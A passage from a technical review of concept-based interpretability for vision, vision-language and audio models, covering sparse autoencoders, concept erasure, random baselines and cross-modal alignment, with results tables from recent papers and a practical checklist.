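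Whether a concept appeared in the right place depended on the image encoder. For atoms that named a visible object, the most active image token lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. With CLIP, an atom for "cat" could be most active on a patch of background, so heatmaps of CLIP-based image tokens are risky to interpret.

Kravets and colleagues then edited objects in 100 COCO photographs. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the image tokens inside the cat's bounding box, in the first three layers. To replace it, they added the direction of another object. They used a language model to judge the resulting descriptions. Each table cell gives the number of clean edits, edits that also introduced invented details, and failures.

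| Method and image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| Ordinary projector, DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| VISTA, CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| SAE in the image encoder, whole image, CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| SAE in the image encoder, selected patches, CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the retrained image tokens use the text directions, because only the projector differs. The comparison with steering through the image encoder is less convincing, because VISTA beats those methods with DINOv2 but fails more often than either of them with CLIP. About half of VISTA's removals also added something that wasn't in the picture. When it removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person with a red scarf sitting there.

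VISTA also produces a new model, and its explanations apply to that model. On GQA, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% with Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained model evidently doesn't always give the same answers as the original.

### From which layer do images and text share directions?

Estimates range from the input to the last layers, largely because researchers compare image tokens with different things.

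When decoded with the logit lens, a model's internal representations of images start to match words in the later layers. In DePALM, the words decoded from early layers matched a concept's images no better than random words did, and the match improved noticeably around layers 20 to 25 of 32. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) likewise describes the common view as alignment from the middle to late layers. But the logit lens applies the model's output matrix to every layer, and that matrix is made for the last one. Parekh and colleagues found that photographs already formed sensible groups in earlier layers, where the decoded words still didn't fit. The late change may therefore reflect when a concept becomes readable as an output word.

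Researchers can also compare image tokens with the language model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before the first layer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that image tokens are already partly aligned with these embeddings. In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) show examples in which a patch of a green apple lies close to the tokens for "Green Apple", and one patch in a picture of five apples lies close to "5". Early in training, the nearest tokens were unrelated, such as "Arts". They also built a connector that makes the relationship explicit by writing every image token as a weighted sum of 19,200 word embeddings, much as SpLiCE does for CLIP.

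*LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with vectors of words in context, taken from any layer. Even before the first layer, image tokens most resembled text from middle layers such as 8 or 16. From about layer 8, they tended to resemble text from the same layer. In some models, including versions of Llama 3, the closest text layer stayed the same throughout.

A mismatch between layers could explain why text SAEs often fit image tokens poorly. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured how well Gemma's text SAEs reconstruct image tokens, compared with text containing the same information. Kravets and colleagues replicated its finding that the fit becomes good only in the final layers, but with Llama-3.1-8B and an ordinary projector, the fit stayed poor in every layer. Each of these SAEs was trained on text activations from a single layer.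 If an image token in layer 2 resembles text activations from layer 16, the layer-2 SAE will fit it badly even though the token shares directions with text. Applying the layer-16 SAE to that token would test this explanation.

The model's design also affects how close image tokens are to text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that image tokens gradually move towards the text when they enter the language model as part of its input sequence, but stay separate when the model feeds image information into individual layers. The evidence is a projection onto three dimensions, which may hide differences in the others.

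High similarity alone does not show that an image token and a word share a concept. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that alignment scores use vectors that have passed through the same blocks. If these blocks add a large common component to every vector, an image token might become (3, 1, 0) and a word (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9, even though the parts that differ, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. An analyst should therefore check whether an image is more similar to its own caption than to unrelated captions.

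Together, the results suggest that some word-like content is present from the start and becomes easier to decode as words in later layers. They don't support naming a single layer for all models.

### Shared and single-modality atoms

In dual encoders, the atoms that contribute most are almost all single-modality. An early experiment suggested that generative models share more atoms between images and text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5, pictures of an ImageNet class and text about it shared some of their most active atoms for most of the classes examined. The paper describes this result as preliminary.

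In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on image and text tokens together at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 256 active atoms per token. A vision-language model described the image regions that activated each atom. A language model summarised the images and texts separately, then judged whether the two summaries agreed.

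They also propose a new SAE, S²AE, to make the visual side of each atom more coherent. It groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions and adds two penalties. Let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ that activate atom $j$. With $N$ atoms and $G$ regions, the penalties are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{es}}=\frac1N\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_g s_j^g\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{gs}}=\frac1G\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g$$

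The first discourages atoms from spreading over several regions. An atom that activates on four patches of one region adds $2^2=4$ to the sum over atoms, but one that activates on a single patch in each of four regions adds $4^2=16$. The second encourages the patches of a region to use the same atoms. Four patches that share one atom add 2, while four patches that each use a different atom add 4.

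The table compares an ordinary Top-K SAE with S²AE. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all described atoms that have the same meaning in images and text.

| Layer | Atoms described in both modalities | Of these, same meaning | Same meaning, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
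| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Most atoms in the ordinary SAE activate for both images and text, but only about a third of those have the same meaning in both. Liao, Yang and Wei report that S²AE makes the atoms that activate for both somewhat more consistent, though one of them still activates for pictures of pugs and for the word "umpire". In three of the four layers, S²AE lowers the share of all atoms that have the same meaning in images and text, because many more atoms activate only for images.

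S²AE also improved the match between atoms' active patches and regions, raising the overlap from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. This gain is partly expected, because the test regions come from the same grouping method as the training penalties. The monosemanticity score also depends on the regions, because Liao, Yang and Wei chose its images partly by how well an atom's active patches matched a region. With S²AE, the score rose for two-modality atoms at every layer but fell for image-only atoms at every layer except layer 5. These results describe what activates the atoms but don't establish how the atoms affect Qwen's answers.

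In LLaVA-NeXT, only 132 of the 2,893 atoms that Lanza and colleagues labelled (5%) were multimodal and 79% were textual, whereas text-only atoms made up at most 7% in Qwen. The models, layers and labelling methods all differ. At layer 5 in Qwen, two-stage labelling produced descriptions for 98.8% of atoms, compared with 66.4% when one model summarised the masked images directly, the method used for LLaVA-NeXT. Lanza and colleagues also assign an atom to one modality if its two descriptions disagree, while Liao, Yang and Wei still count it as active for both.

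So these models don't clearly show the sharp division found in dual encoders, but neither study finds that most atoms have a common meaning across modalities. Both studies count atoms equally, so a few strong shared atoms could still account for much of the representation. Measuring energy by modality would help settle this. The alignment term based on the Iso-Energy assumption is harder to transfer because it needs matching pairs, and no particular word matches an image patch.

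### Asking the model to explain itself

A user can also ask a generative model why it called an animal a dog, and it might answer that the animal has floppy ears and fur. This explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that led to "dog". The model generates it like any other text, one token at a time, with its earlier answer now part of the input. Since most dogs have fur, the model could give the same explanation without having used the fur in the picture.

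The labels from LLaVA-OV-72B are also generated text and can be wrong. But they describe recorded activations of a different model, so an analyst can check whether "floppy ears" predicts when the atom activates on new images, and can change the atom to see how this affects the answer. A model's explanation of its own answer doesn't specify an atom, layer or position. To test it, an analyst must either first find the internal component it supposedly refers to, or change the image and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

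## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tennis" rather than "badminton", and the explanation is that an atom named "sports ball" was active. This explanation involves four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is in the image | Look at the photograph | A ball is visible |
| The name fits the component | Compare the atom's activations with labels on new images | The atom activates for most pictures of balls |
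| The component encodes the concept | Erase the ball from the picture and change nothing else | The atom stays active |
| The prediction depends on the component | Set the atom to zero inside the model | The answer is still "tennis" |

The atom stays active because it responds to courts and rackets, which often appear with balls. Removing the atom hardly matters because it lowers both scores by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 4.4 for "tennis" and from 3.0 to 2.5 for "badminton", so "tennis" still has the higher score. Someone who checked only the photograph would see a ball and accept the explanation.

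An explanation can also give the wrong name to a component that does affect the prediction. If the atom had decided the answer, ablating it would have changed the prediction, but the ball still wouldn't have been the reason. Ablation tests a component's effect on the prediction and can't show whether its name is correct.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a real atom much like this one. It was the best match for the COCO label "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball.

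### Scoring atoms against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and compared the atoms with existing human labels, 312 attributes for the birds in CUB and 80 object categories in COCO. They count an atom as on if its activation is above zero, and measure its agreement with a label by F1. Because an SAE may split one attribute among several atoms, they also build groups of up to three:

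1. Choose the atom that best matches the label, with precision counting more than recall.
2. Set aside the labelled pictures that this atom already covers.
3. Choose the atom that best matches the remaining pictures, and stop when the group's F1 no longer rises.

A group of atoms is active if any of its atoms is active. Suppose ten pictures show a striped belly, and one atom activates only for five of them and another only for the other five. Each atom alone has an F1 of 0.67, while the pair has an F1 of 1.

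A good match may still come from something that accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect: 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. Their score for the response to these edits is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

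where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change, from off (0) to on (1), in the atoms matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. Take 100 birds whose bellies change from solid to striped. If the "striped" atoms switch on in 60 pairs and off in 10, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "solid" atoms switch off in 40 and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8.

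This score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the match with labels also fell clearly. Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues proposed over whole SAEs. This average changed little, so a high value is not evidence that training found real concepts. The score was meant for single atoms, so it may still be useful for ranking atoms within one SAE.

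Larger dictionaries match more labels partly by chance, since the matches of an untrained SAE also improve with size. Even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted that baseline, agreement with labels kept rising up to 2,048 atoms for Top-K SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The fall was milder with DINOv2, and for two of the SAE types, reconstruction of the bird embeddings got worse as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. The best size could therefore be larger for an SAE trained on millions of images.

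The edits also affected atoms that they should not have. Changing one attribute of a bird switched the atom groups for 21% of the untouched attributes, and removing an object switched 12% of the groups for other objects. One in five is a lot for a change to one attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. When they rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about a tenth, so imperfect edits may explain some of the effect.

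Linear classifiers trained on the labels did much better than any SAE, so a missing atom doesn't show that the attribute is missing from the embedding.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 directions active in each vector. The SAEs had the correct number of total and active atoms. When some directions were common and others rare, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

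With so many directions in so few dimensions, many combinations of atoms come close to the same vector. The artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to CLIP. But Dhimoïla and colleagues also found, using artificial embeddings, that an SAE can reconstruct well with mostly the wrong atoms.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first keeps the atoms' directions random and trains only the encoder. The second keeps the encoder's weights random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate an atom. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

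| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.90 | 0.88 | | above 0.7 for about 30% of atoms |
| Detecting a concept with one atom | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

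The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each atom, and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs. Guessing would score 0.5 in the second and third rows.

Mainly the soft-frozen baseline supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that baseline is far from random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction worth learning, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing but came close at detecting concepts, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 atoms has many chances to contain one that fits.

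The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. Experiments by Klotz and colleagues support that reading, since trained SAEs beat untrained ones on labels and edited images. But an untrained SAE is easier to beat than a soft-frozen one, so a soft-frozen SAE would be a better baseline for SAEs on CLIP too.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found, using automatic scoring, that the atoms were about as interpretable as those from SAEs trained on real models. An interpretable atom may therefore reflect a pattern in the data that the model never learned. For example, an untrained image encoder would probably give blue pictures and green pictures different embeddings.

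According to a comment summarising their replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to the scoring procedure. The version listed for ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the finding to "many settings".

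### Interpretability scores that disagree

If an atom's description is accurate, a reader should be able to use it to predict when the atom activates. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this test from language models to images:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA-1.5 caption every cell.
2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activate the atom, and ask what they have in common.
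3. Give it captions for five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

They trained three kinds of SAE on patch vectors from three image encoders and three datasets. The table averages the nine combinations for each kind:

| SAE | Atoms active | Variance reproduced | Monosemanticity | Prediction score |
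|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Reconstruction is almost the same for all three SAEs, but their prediction scores differ by a factor of four. Matching pursuit has the best prediction score and the lowest monosemanticity, so an analyst would trust a different SAE depending on which measure they used. Across all 27 SAEs, the two measures did not correlate strongly with each other or with standard measures such as sparsity.

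The ReLU and Top-K SAEs are hardly sparse, with half or a fifth of all atoms active, so their low scores are weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use. Short captions can also lower a score because they omit visual detail. Shuffling the captions reduced one SAE's score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do affect the score. Chiaburu and colleagues regard their results as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, but a model may represent concepts as directions that an SAE fails to find.

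### Ablation when atoms overlap

Before ablating an atom, an analyst should rebuild the embedding from all its atoms and check whether the prediction changes, because reconstruction error alone may change it. For this reason, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* excluded SpLiCE-based erasure for one type of network.

Setting an atom to zero doesn't always remove its concept. Let $s$ and $q$ be the unit-length directions of a "striped" atom and a "zebra" atom, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If both have an activation of 1, the rebuilt embedding is $s+q$, and its dot product with $s$ is $1+0.6=1.6$. Setting the striped atom to zero still leaves 0.6, because the zebra atom also points partly towards stripes. So if the prediction stays the same, stripes may still have contributed to it.

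Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much such overlap matters in practice. For atoms $p_i$ and $p_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, the effective interference is

$$I_{ij}=(p_i\cdot p_j)\;\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.6 have an interference of 0.6 if both always have an activation of 1, and 0 if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on a small language model, with 16,384 atoms of which 40 were active. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, as most have, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction. Even after they partly cancelled, 15–25% remained. Atoms are therefore not independent parts that an analyst can remove one at a time without regard to the others.

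Costa and Tolooshams also found that the overlap between directions increased during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. A measure based only on the angles between atoms would miss that fall. They did not test vision-language models, and they stress that interference doesn't show whether an atom is interpretable or affects the model's behaviour.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* proposes an erasure that also removes the overlap. It changes the embedding so that its dot product with every erased concept is 0 and its dot products with the other concepts stay the same. In the zebra example, the result is $2.5q-1.5s$. Its dot product with "striped" is 0 and with "zebra" is still 1.6, but it contains a negative amount of stripes and 2.5 times as much zebra as before. The model may never have processed such a vector, so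 its prediction could change because the input is unusual.

An alternative, LEACE, uses labelled examples to change embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. It requires more resources, and a nonlinear part of the model might still detect the concept.

### Replacing a concept

Replacement is a stricter test than removal because the model must give a particular new answer. RAVEL, the editing benchmark that Korznikov and colleagues used, applies this test to facts. It copies the activations of selected atoms from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". If those atoms encode the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

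The equivalent for images would be to copy the activations of the "striped" atoms from an image of a zebra to an image of a horse. The prediction should move towards "zebra", and a description of the background should stay the same.

Passing a causal test doesn't prove that the concepts are correct. SAEs with random directions also made some RAVEL edits work, probably because the benchmark learns which of the many atoms to swap. Causal tests therefore need a random baseline, just as descriptive tests do.

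### The smallest sets of concepts

Ablating concepts one at a time can miss a concept that matters if others can make up for its absence. Suppose a model's score for "zebra" over "horse" is −1 plus 2.0 for stripes, 0.6 for a savanna and 0.6 for an acacia tree, and it outputs "zebra" if the score is above zero. The score is 2.2 with all three concepts and 0.2 without stripes, so removing stripes alone doesn't change the output, even though they are the strongest evidence for "zebra".

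*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* therefore searches for sets. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. "Smallest" means that no concept can be left out. The example has two of each:

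| Type | Concepts | Total after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | stripes | 1.0 |
| Abductive | savanna, acacia tree | 0.2 |
| Contrastive | stripes, savanna | −0.4 |
| Contrastive | stripes, acacia tree | −0.4 |

Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and the search uses this relationship to find both kinds together.

A set is strictly sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every combination of the other concepts, and 150 concepts have far too many combinations to test. The method assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction, so one run of the model per set is enough. This assumption fails if the zebra is also dusty and "brown" contributes −1.5. Stripes alone give 1.0, but stripes with brown give −0.5, so stripes aren't strictly sufficient even though they would pass the single-run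 test. The paper reports evidence that the assumption holds in its experiments.

The experiments covered CLIP and two older types of image network, on photographs and satellite images. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but far fewer were enough to describe a behaviour, such as all the pictures of trucks that a model failed to recognise. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, five or fewer sets of concepts were enough to cover every picture under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets did.

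The results also depended on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, the same search found an average of about 1,602 contrastive sets per picture with orthogonal erasure, 56 with SpLiCE and 167 with LEACE. Sets that appear with more than one method deserve more weight.

Some concept sets make little sense. For CLIP's correct classifications of annual cropland, "fairy" alone and "coal" alone were among the five explanations that applied to the most images. The erasure result may still be correct if "fairy" is just the nearest word for some visual pattern. The orthogonal erasure also leaves in place everything that the vocabulary can't express, so a concept that seems sufficient may be sufficient only in combination with what is left.

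### Comparing training runs

Retraining an SAE from a different random start shows which atoms depend on chance. When Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for SigLIP 2, only the frequently used atoms agreed well between runs.

Two SAE runs can disagree without either being wrong. One might represent a zebra with a single atom and the other with "striped" and "horse", and both could be useful descriptions. But an explanation that appears in only one run shouldn't be presented as the model's own way of dividing up the image.

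Agreement between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) does not prove that their explanations are true of the model. Two SAEs with frozen random directions would agree perfectly if they started from the same random numbers. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs consistently favoured common directions, so repeated runs could agree on those and all miss the same rare ones.

### Whether people can use the explanations

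Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people the same task as their language model for two atoms, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. The participants described what the pictures had in common and then predicted the atom's activation on other pictures. Their predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. On 14 pictures, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. With two atoms and so few pictures, this is only weak support for replacing people with a language model.

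The study measured whether people can predict an atom, not whether they can predict the model's answer. Several of the experiments on CLIP used ratings of whether a name fits an atom's pictures, which don't measure whether people can predict the answer either. The heatmap study by Kim and colleagues came closer, because participants had to say what a network relied on.

Researchers could test whether concept explanations are useful in practice by showing one group of people a model's predictions with explanations and another group the same predictions without them. Both groups would then predict the model's answers for new pictures. Many of those pictures should be ones the model gets wrong, because otherwise people can score well by naming what they see.

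### A checklist

1. **Random baseline.** Repeat the evaluation with random words, an untrained SAE and, if possible, a soft-frozen one. If the scores are similar, don't use them as evidence for the concepts. To claim that the model learned a concept, compare it with a randomly initialised model as well.
2. **Held-out concepts.** Choose the dictionary size and the names with one set of images and labels, and test them with another. Include labels that played no part in those choices, and pictures in which the concept appears without its usual company, such as a tennis ball on a kitchen table.
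3. **Ablation.** Check that rebuilding the embedding leaves the prediction unchanged, then remove the concept and compare the effect with removing random components of similar strength. Test small groups as well as single concepts, and use a second erasure method.
4. **Second training run.** Retrain with a different random start, and report only the atoms that reappear, or mark the others as uncertain.
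5. **Human check.** Ask people who haven't seen the assigned names to describe the atoms. If the explanations are meant to help users anticipate the model, test whether they improve predictions of its answers, including its mistakes.

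## Applying the methods to multimodal models without language

Some multimodal models have no text encoder. One might match microscope images of tumours to gene expression, a measurement of how active each gene is. Another might match a satellite's optical images to its radar images. Most steps of a concept explanation are operations on vectors and don't involve words:

| Step | Uses words? | What it requires without words |
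|---|---|---|
| Choosing a concept vocabulary | Yes | Example inputs or a database of expert labels |
| Scoring an input against a word | Yes | A map into the space of a model with a text encoder |
| Learning a dictionary | No | Embeddings |
| Scoring atoms by modality | No | Inputs of both kinds |
| Matching atoms across modalities | No | Matching pairs |
| Naming an atom | Yes | Example inputs or a database of expert labels |
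| Ablation, retraining, random baselines | No | A prediction to measure |

Dhimoïla and colleagues state their Iso-Energy assumption for any set of domains, and their alignment term needs matching pairs but no text. Satellites and robots can produce such pairs as they operate, for example when a camera and a force sensor record the same moment. Even an unnamed atom can be useful, because an analyst can show that a prediction depends on it, but explaining to a reader what the atom represents is harder.

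### Borrowing words through a linear map

An image model trained without text can borrow CLIP's words. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran the ImageNet training images through both models and fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict CLIP's image embedding $f_t(x)$ from the other model's embedding $f_s(x)$:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{x}\bigl\|W^{\top}f_s(x)+b-f_t(x)\bigr\|_2^2$$

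Fitting the map requires only images. Afterwards an analyst can compare the mapped embedding of any picture with the text embedding of any phrase.

With words borrowed from a larger CLIP model, models of about 25 million parameters that were trained only on ImageNet could sort pictures into broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, from the names alone. They beat the CLIP model in a few cases, particularly colour recognition. On a dataset with labelled attributes, ranking pictures by their similarity to an attribute's name gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.8. A concept bottleneck built on these similarities reached 93.8% accuracy, though similarities to random strings can also support accurate classifiers.

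The map also works in the other direction, from vectors to words. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the class weight vectors of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and had a language model caption them. In a human study, the captions described the right class in more than 92% of cases.

A linear map can lose information. If the image model's embeddings have 2,048 numbers and CLIP's have 512, the map discards at least 1,536 independent directions. It keeps what helps predict CLIP's embeddings, so it loses patterns that CLIP doesn't encode, even if the image model relies on them.

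The map can also add concepts that the image model doesn't have. For example, a model might output 1 for striped animals and 0 for all others, and have no information about colour. If every striped animal in the training images is a zebra, CLIP's value for "black and white" is also 1 for those images and 0 for the rest, so the best map copies the model's output. A tiger then gets a full score for "black and white" because stripes and that colouring occurred together in the training images, even though the model didn't detect colour.

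The method also requires inputs that both models accept. Suppose a tumour model takes images and gene expression profiles. CLIP can't process the profiles, so a map into CLIP's space could be used to name concepts only in the model's image encoder.

### What an audio-text model leaves out

For sound, the counterpart of CLIP is CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), which matches recordings to captions. It could lend its words to other audio models, but it has a modality gap of its own. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, looked for what its audio and text embeddings share. Let the rows of $A$ and $T$ be the centred embeddings of matching recordings and captions. They search for a text direction $u$ and an audio direction $v$, each of length 1, that maximise

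$$u^{\top}(T^{\top}A)\,v$$

The covariance between the two projections is large if they vary a lot and rise and fall together. A singular value decomposition of $T^{\top}A$ gives the pair of directions with the largest covariance, then the best pair at right angles to it, and so on. For 19,195 matching data pairs, the calculation took less than 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor.

In a CLAP model with 1,024 numbers per embedding, only about the first 100 pairs of text and audio directions mattered for matching recordings with captions. Comparing each text direction with its paired audio direction added an average of 0.1937 to the similarity between a recording and its caption, and the first 100 pairs accounted for 0.1931 of that. Other CLAP models also had about 100 strong pairs.

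Zhu and colleagues then tested how well audio can stand in for text. They trained a captioning model on text embeddings and gave it audio embeddings when testing. The table shows SPIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, on two sets of recordings:

| Embeddings given to the captioning model | Clotho | AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.6 | 23.3 |
| Shifted by the difference between the averages | 20.7 | 30.4 |
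| Rebuilt from the first 100 directions of each modality | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| The 100 projection values alone | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Unchanged, with the captioning model trained on audio | 26.8 | 40.3 |

Shifting the averages helps less than keeping the 100 shared values, so the gap between audio and text is more than a difference in averages. The third and fourth rows use the same 100 values, but the third converts them back using separate audio and text directions. Its lower score suggests that a concept's audio direction differs from its text direction, as Lee and colleagues found for images and text.

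The other 924 directions hold roughly 13% of the squared length of the centred audio embeddings and 17% for text, judging by their average lengths. A captioning model that received only these directions scored 6.9 on Clotho, compared with 3.9 for one that received no input. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these directions contain little information useful for captions. However, captions rarely describe a room's echo or a microphone's quality, so a captioning test can't show whether the directions encode them. An explanation that uses CLAP's words would miss such properties even if an audio model depended on them.

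Keeping only 100 values also lowered retrieval accuracy. On AudioCaps, a correct caption ranked first for 40.7% of recordings with the full embeddings and 36.9% with the shortened ones. When the directions came from Clotho instead, the figure was 35.0%.

The directions are also imperfect concepts. The captions that score highest on the strongest direction describe traffic and birdsong together, and those for a weaker one describe coins and percussion. Still, only the interpretation of the directions relied on captions. The decomposition uses no words and would work on any two modalities with matching pairs.

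### Concepts defined by examples

People can recognise a concept from examples without a word for it. Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *SHARCS*, train a model whose concepts have no names. A separate encoder for each modality converts an input into concept scores between 0 and 1, and a further layer converts these into shared scores $s$. For two modalities, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|s_1-s_2\|_2$$

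The first term prevents the model from giving every item the same scores, and the second brings an item's shared scores in two modalities closer together. The final prediction uses the shared scores from both modalities.

To display a concept, the method rounds the shared scores to 0 or 1, groups training items with the same pattern and shows the item closest to the group's average. To explain an input from a modality that is hard to read, it retrieves the nearest items from the other modality. For example, it can explain a graph (a set of connected points) made from a picture of a six by retrieving a handwritten six.

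Dominici and colleagues tested SHARCS on four small tasks, three of them without language. The comparison model has the same kind of concept scores but no shared space. Completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree given only the concept cluster each input belongs to. The last two columns show results after replacing one modality with the other. Each cell gives the comparison model's result first, then SHARCS's.

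| Task | Accuracy | Completeness | First modality replaced | Second modality replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle (table and graph) | 99.0% / 98.7% | 88.0% / 96.0% | 68.0% / 98.6% | 57.0% / 91.9% |
| Sum of two digits (image and graph) | 88.2% / 89.6% | 57.0% / 83.1% | 13.7% / 98.0% | 10.8% / 82.5% |
| One digit in two halves (image and graph) | 93.9% / 94.0% | 71.5% / 85.0% | 89.4% / 96.5% | 13.4% / 55.1% |
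| Does the caption fit? (image and text) | 90.1% / 90.2% | 60.0% / 78.5% | 51.4% / 93.1% | 48.6% / 93.4% |

The shared space hardly affected accuracy, but it made the concepts more complete and let one modality replace the other. The paper calls this handling a missing modality, although the model still receives the same information in the other modality. For example, if the task is to add a six shown as an image to a four shown as a graph, the test supplies the four as a second image. The model finds the training graph whose shared scores are closest to those of this image and uses that graph's scores. Accuracy can be higher with a modality "missing" than with both present, possibly because two inputs of the same kind are easier to process.

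The concepts perform less well in retrieval. In the caption task, where scenes contain simple objects, Dominici and colleagues checked whether an item retrieved from the other modality had the same properties as the original. Depending on the direction of the search, shape matched in 51% or 57% of cases and colour in 28% or 30%. Material matched in 53% or 54%, barely more than guessing between metal and rubber would give. Two items can therefore be close in the shared space but differ in properties a person would notice.

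Examples are also ambiguous. A picture of a red metal ball could stand for "red", "metal" or "ball", so a reader needs several examples that differ in everything except the concept, and some that lack it. Like other bottlenecks, SHARCS trains a new model rather than explaining an existing one.

### The same concept in pictures and sounds

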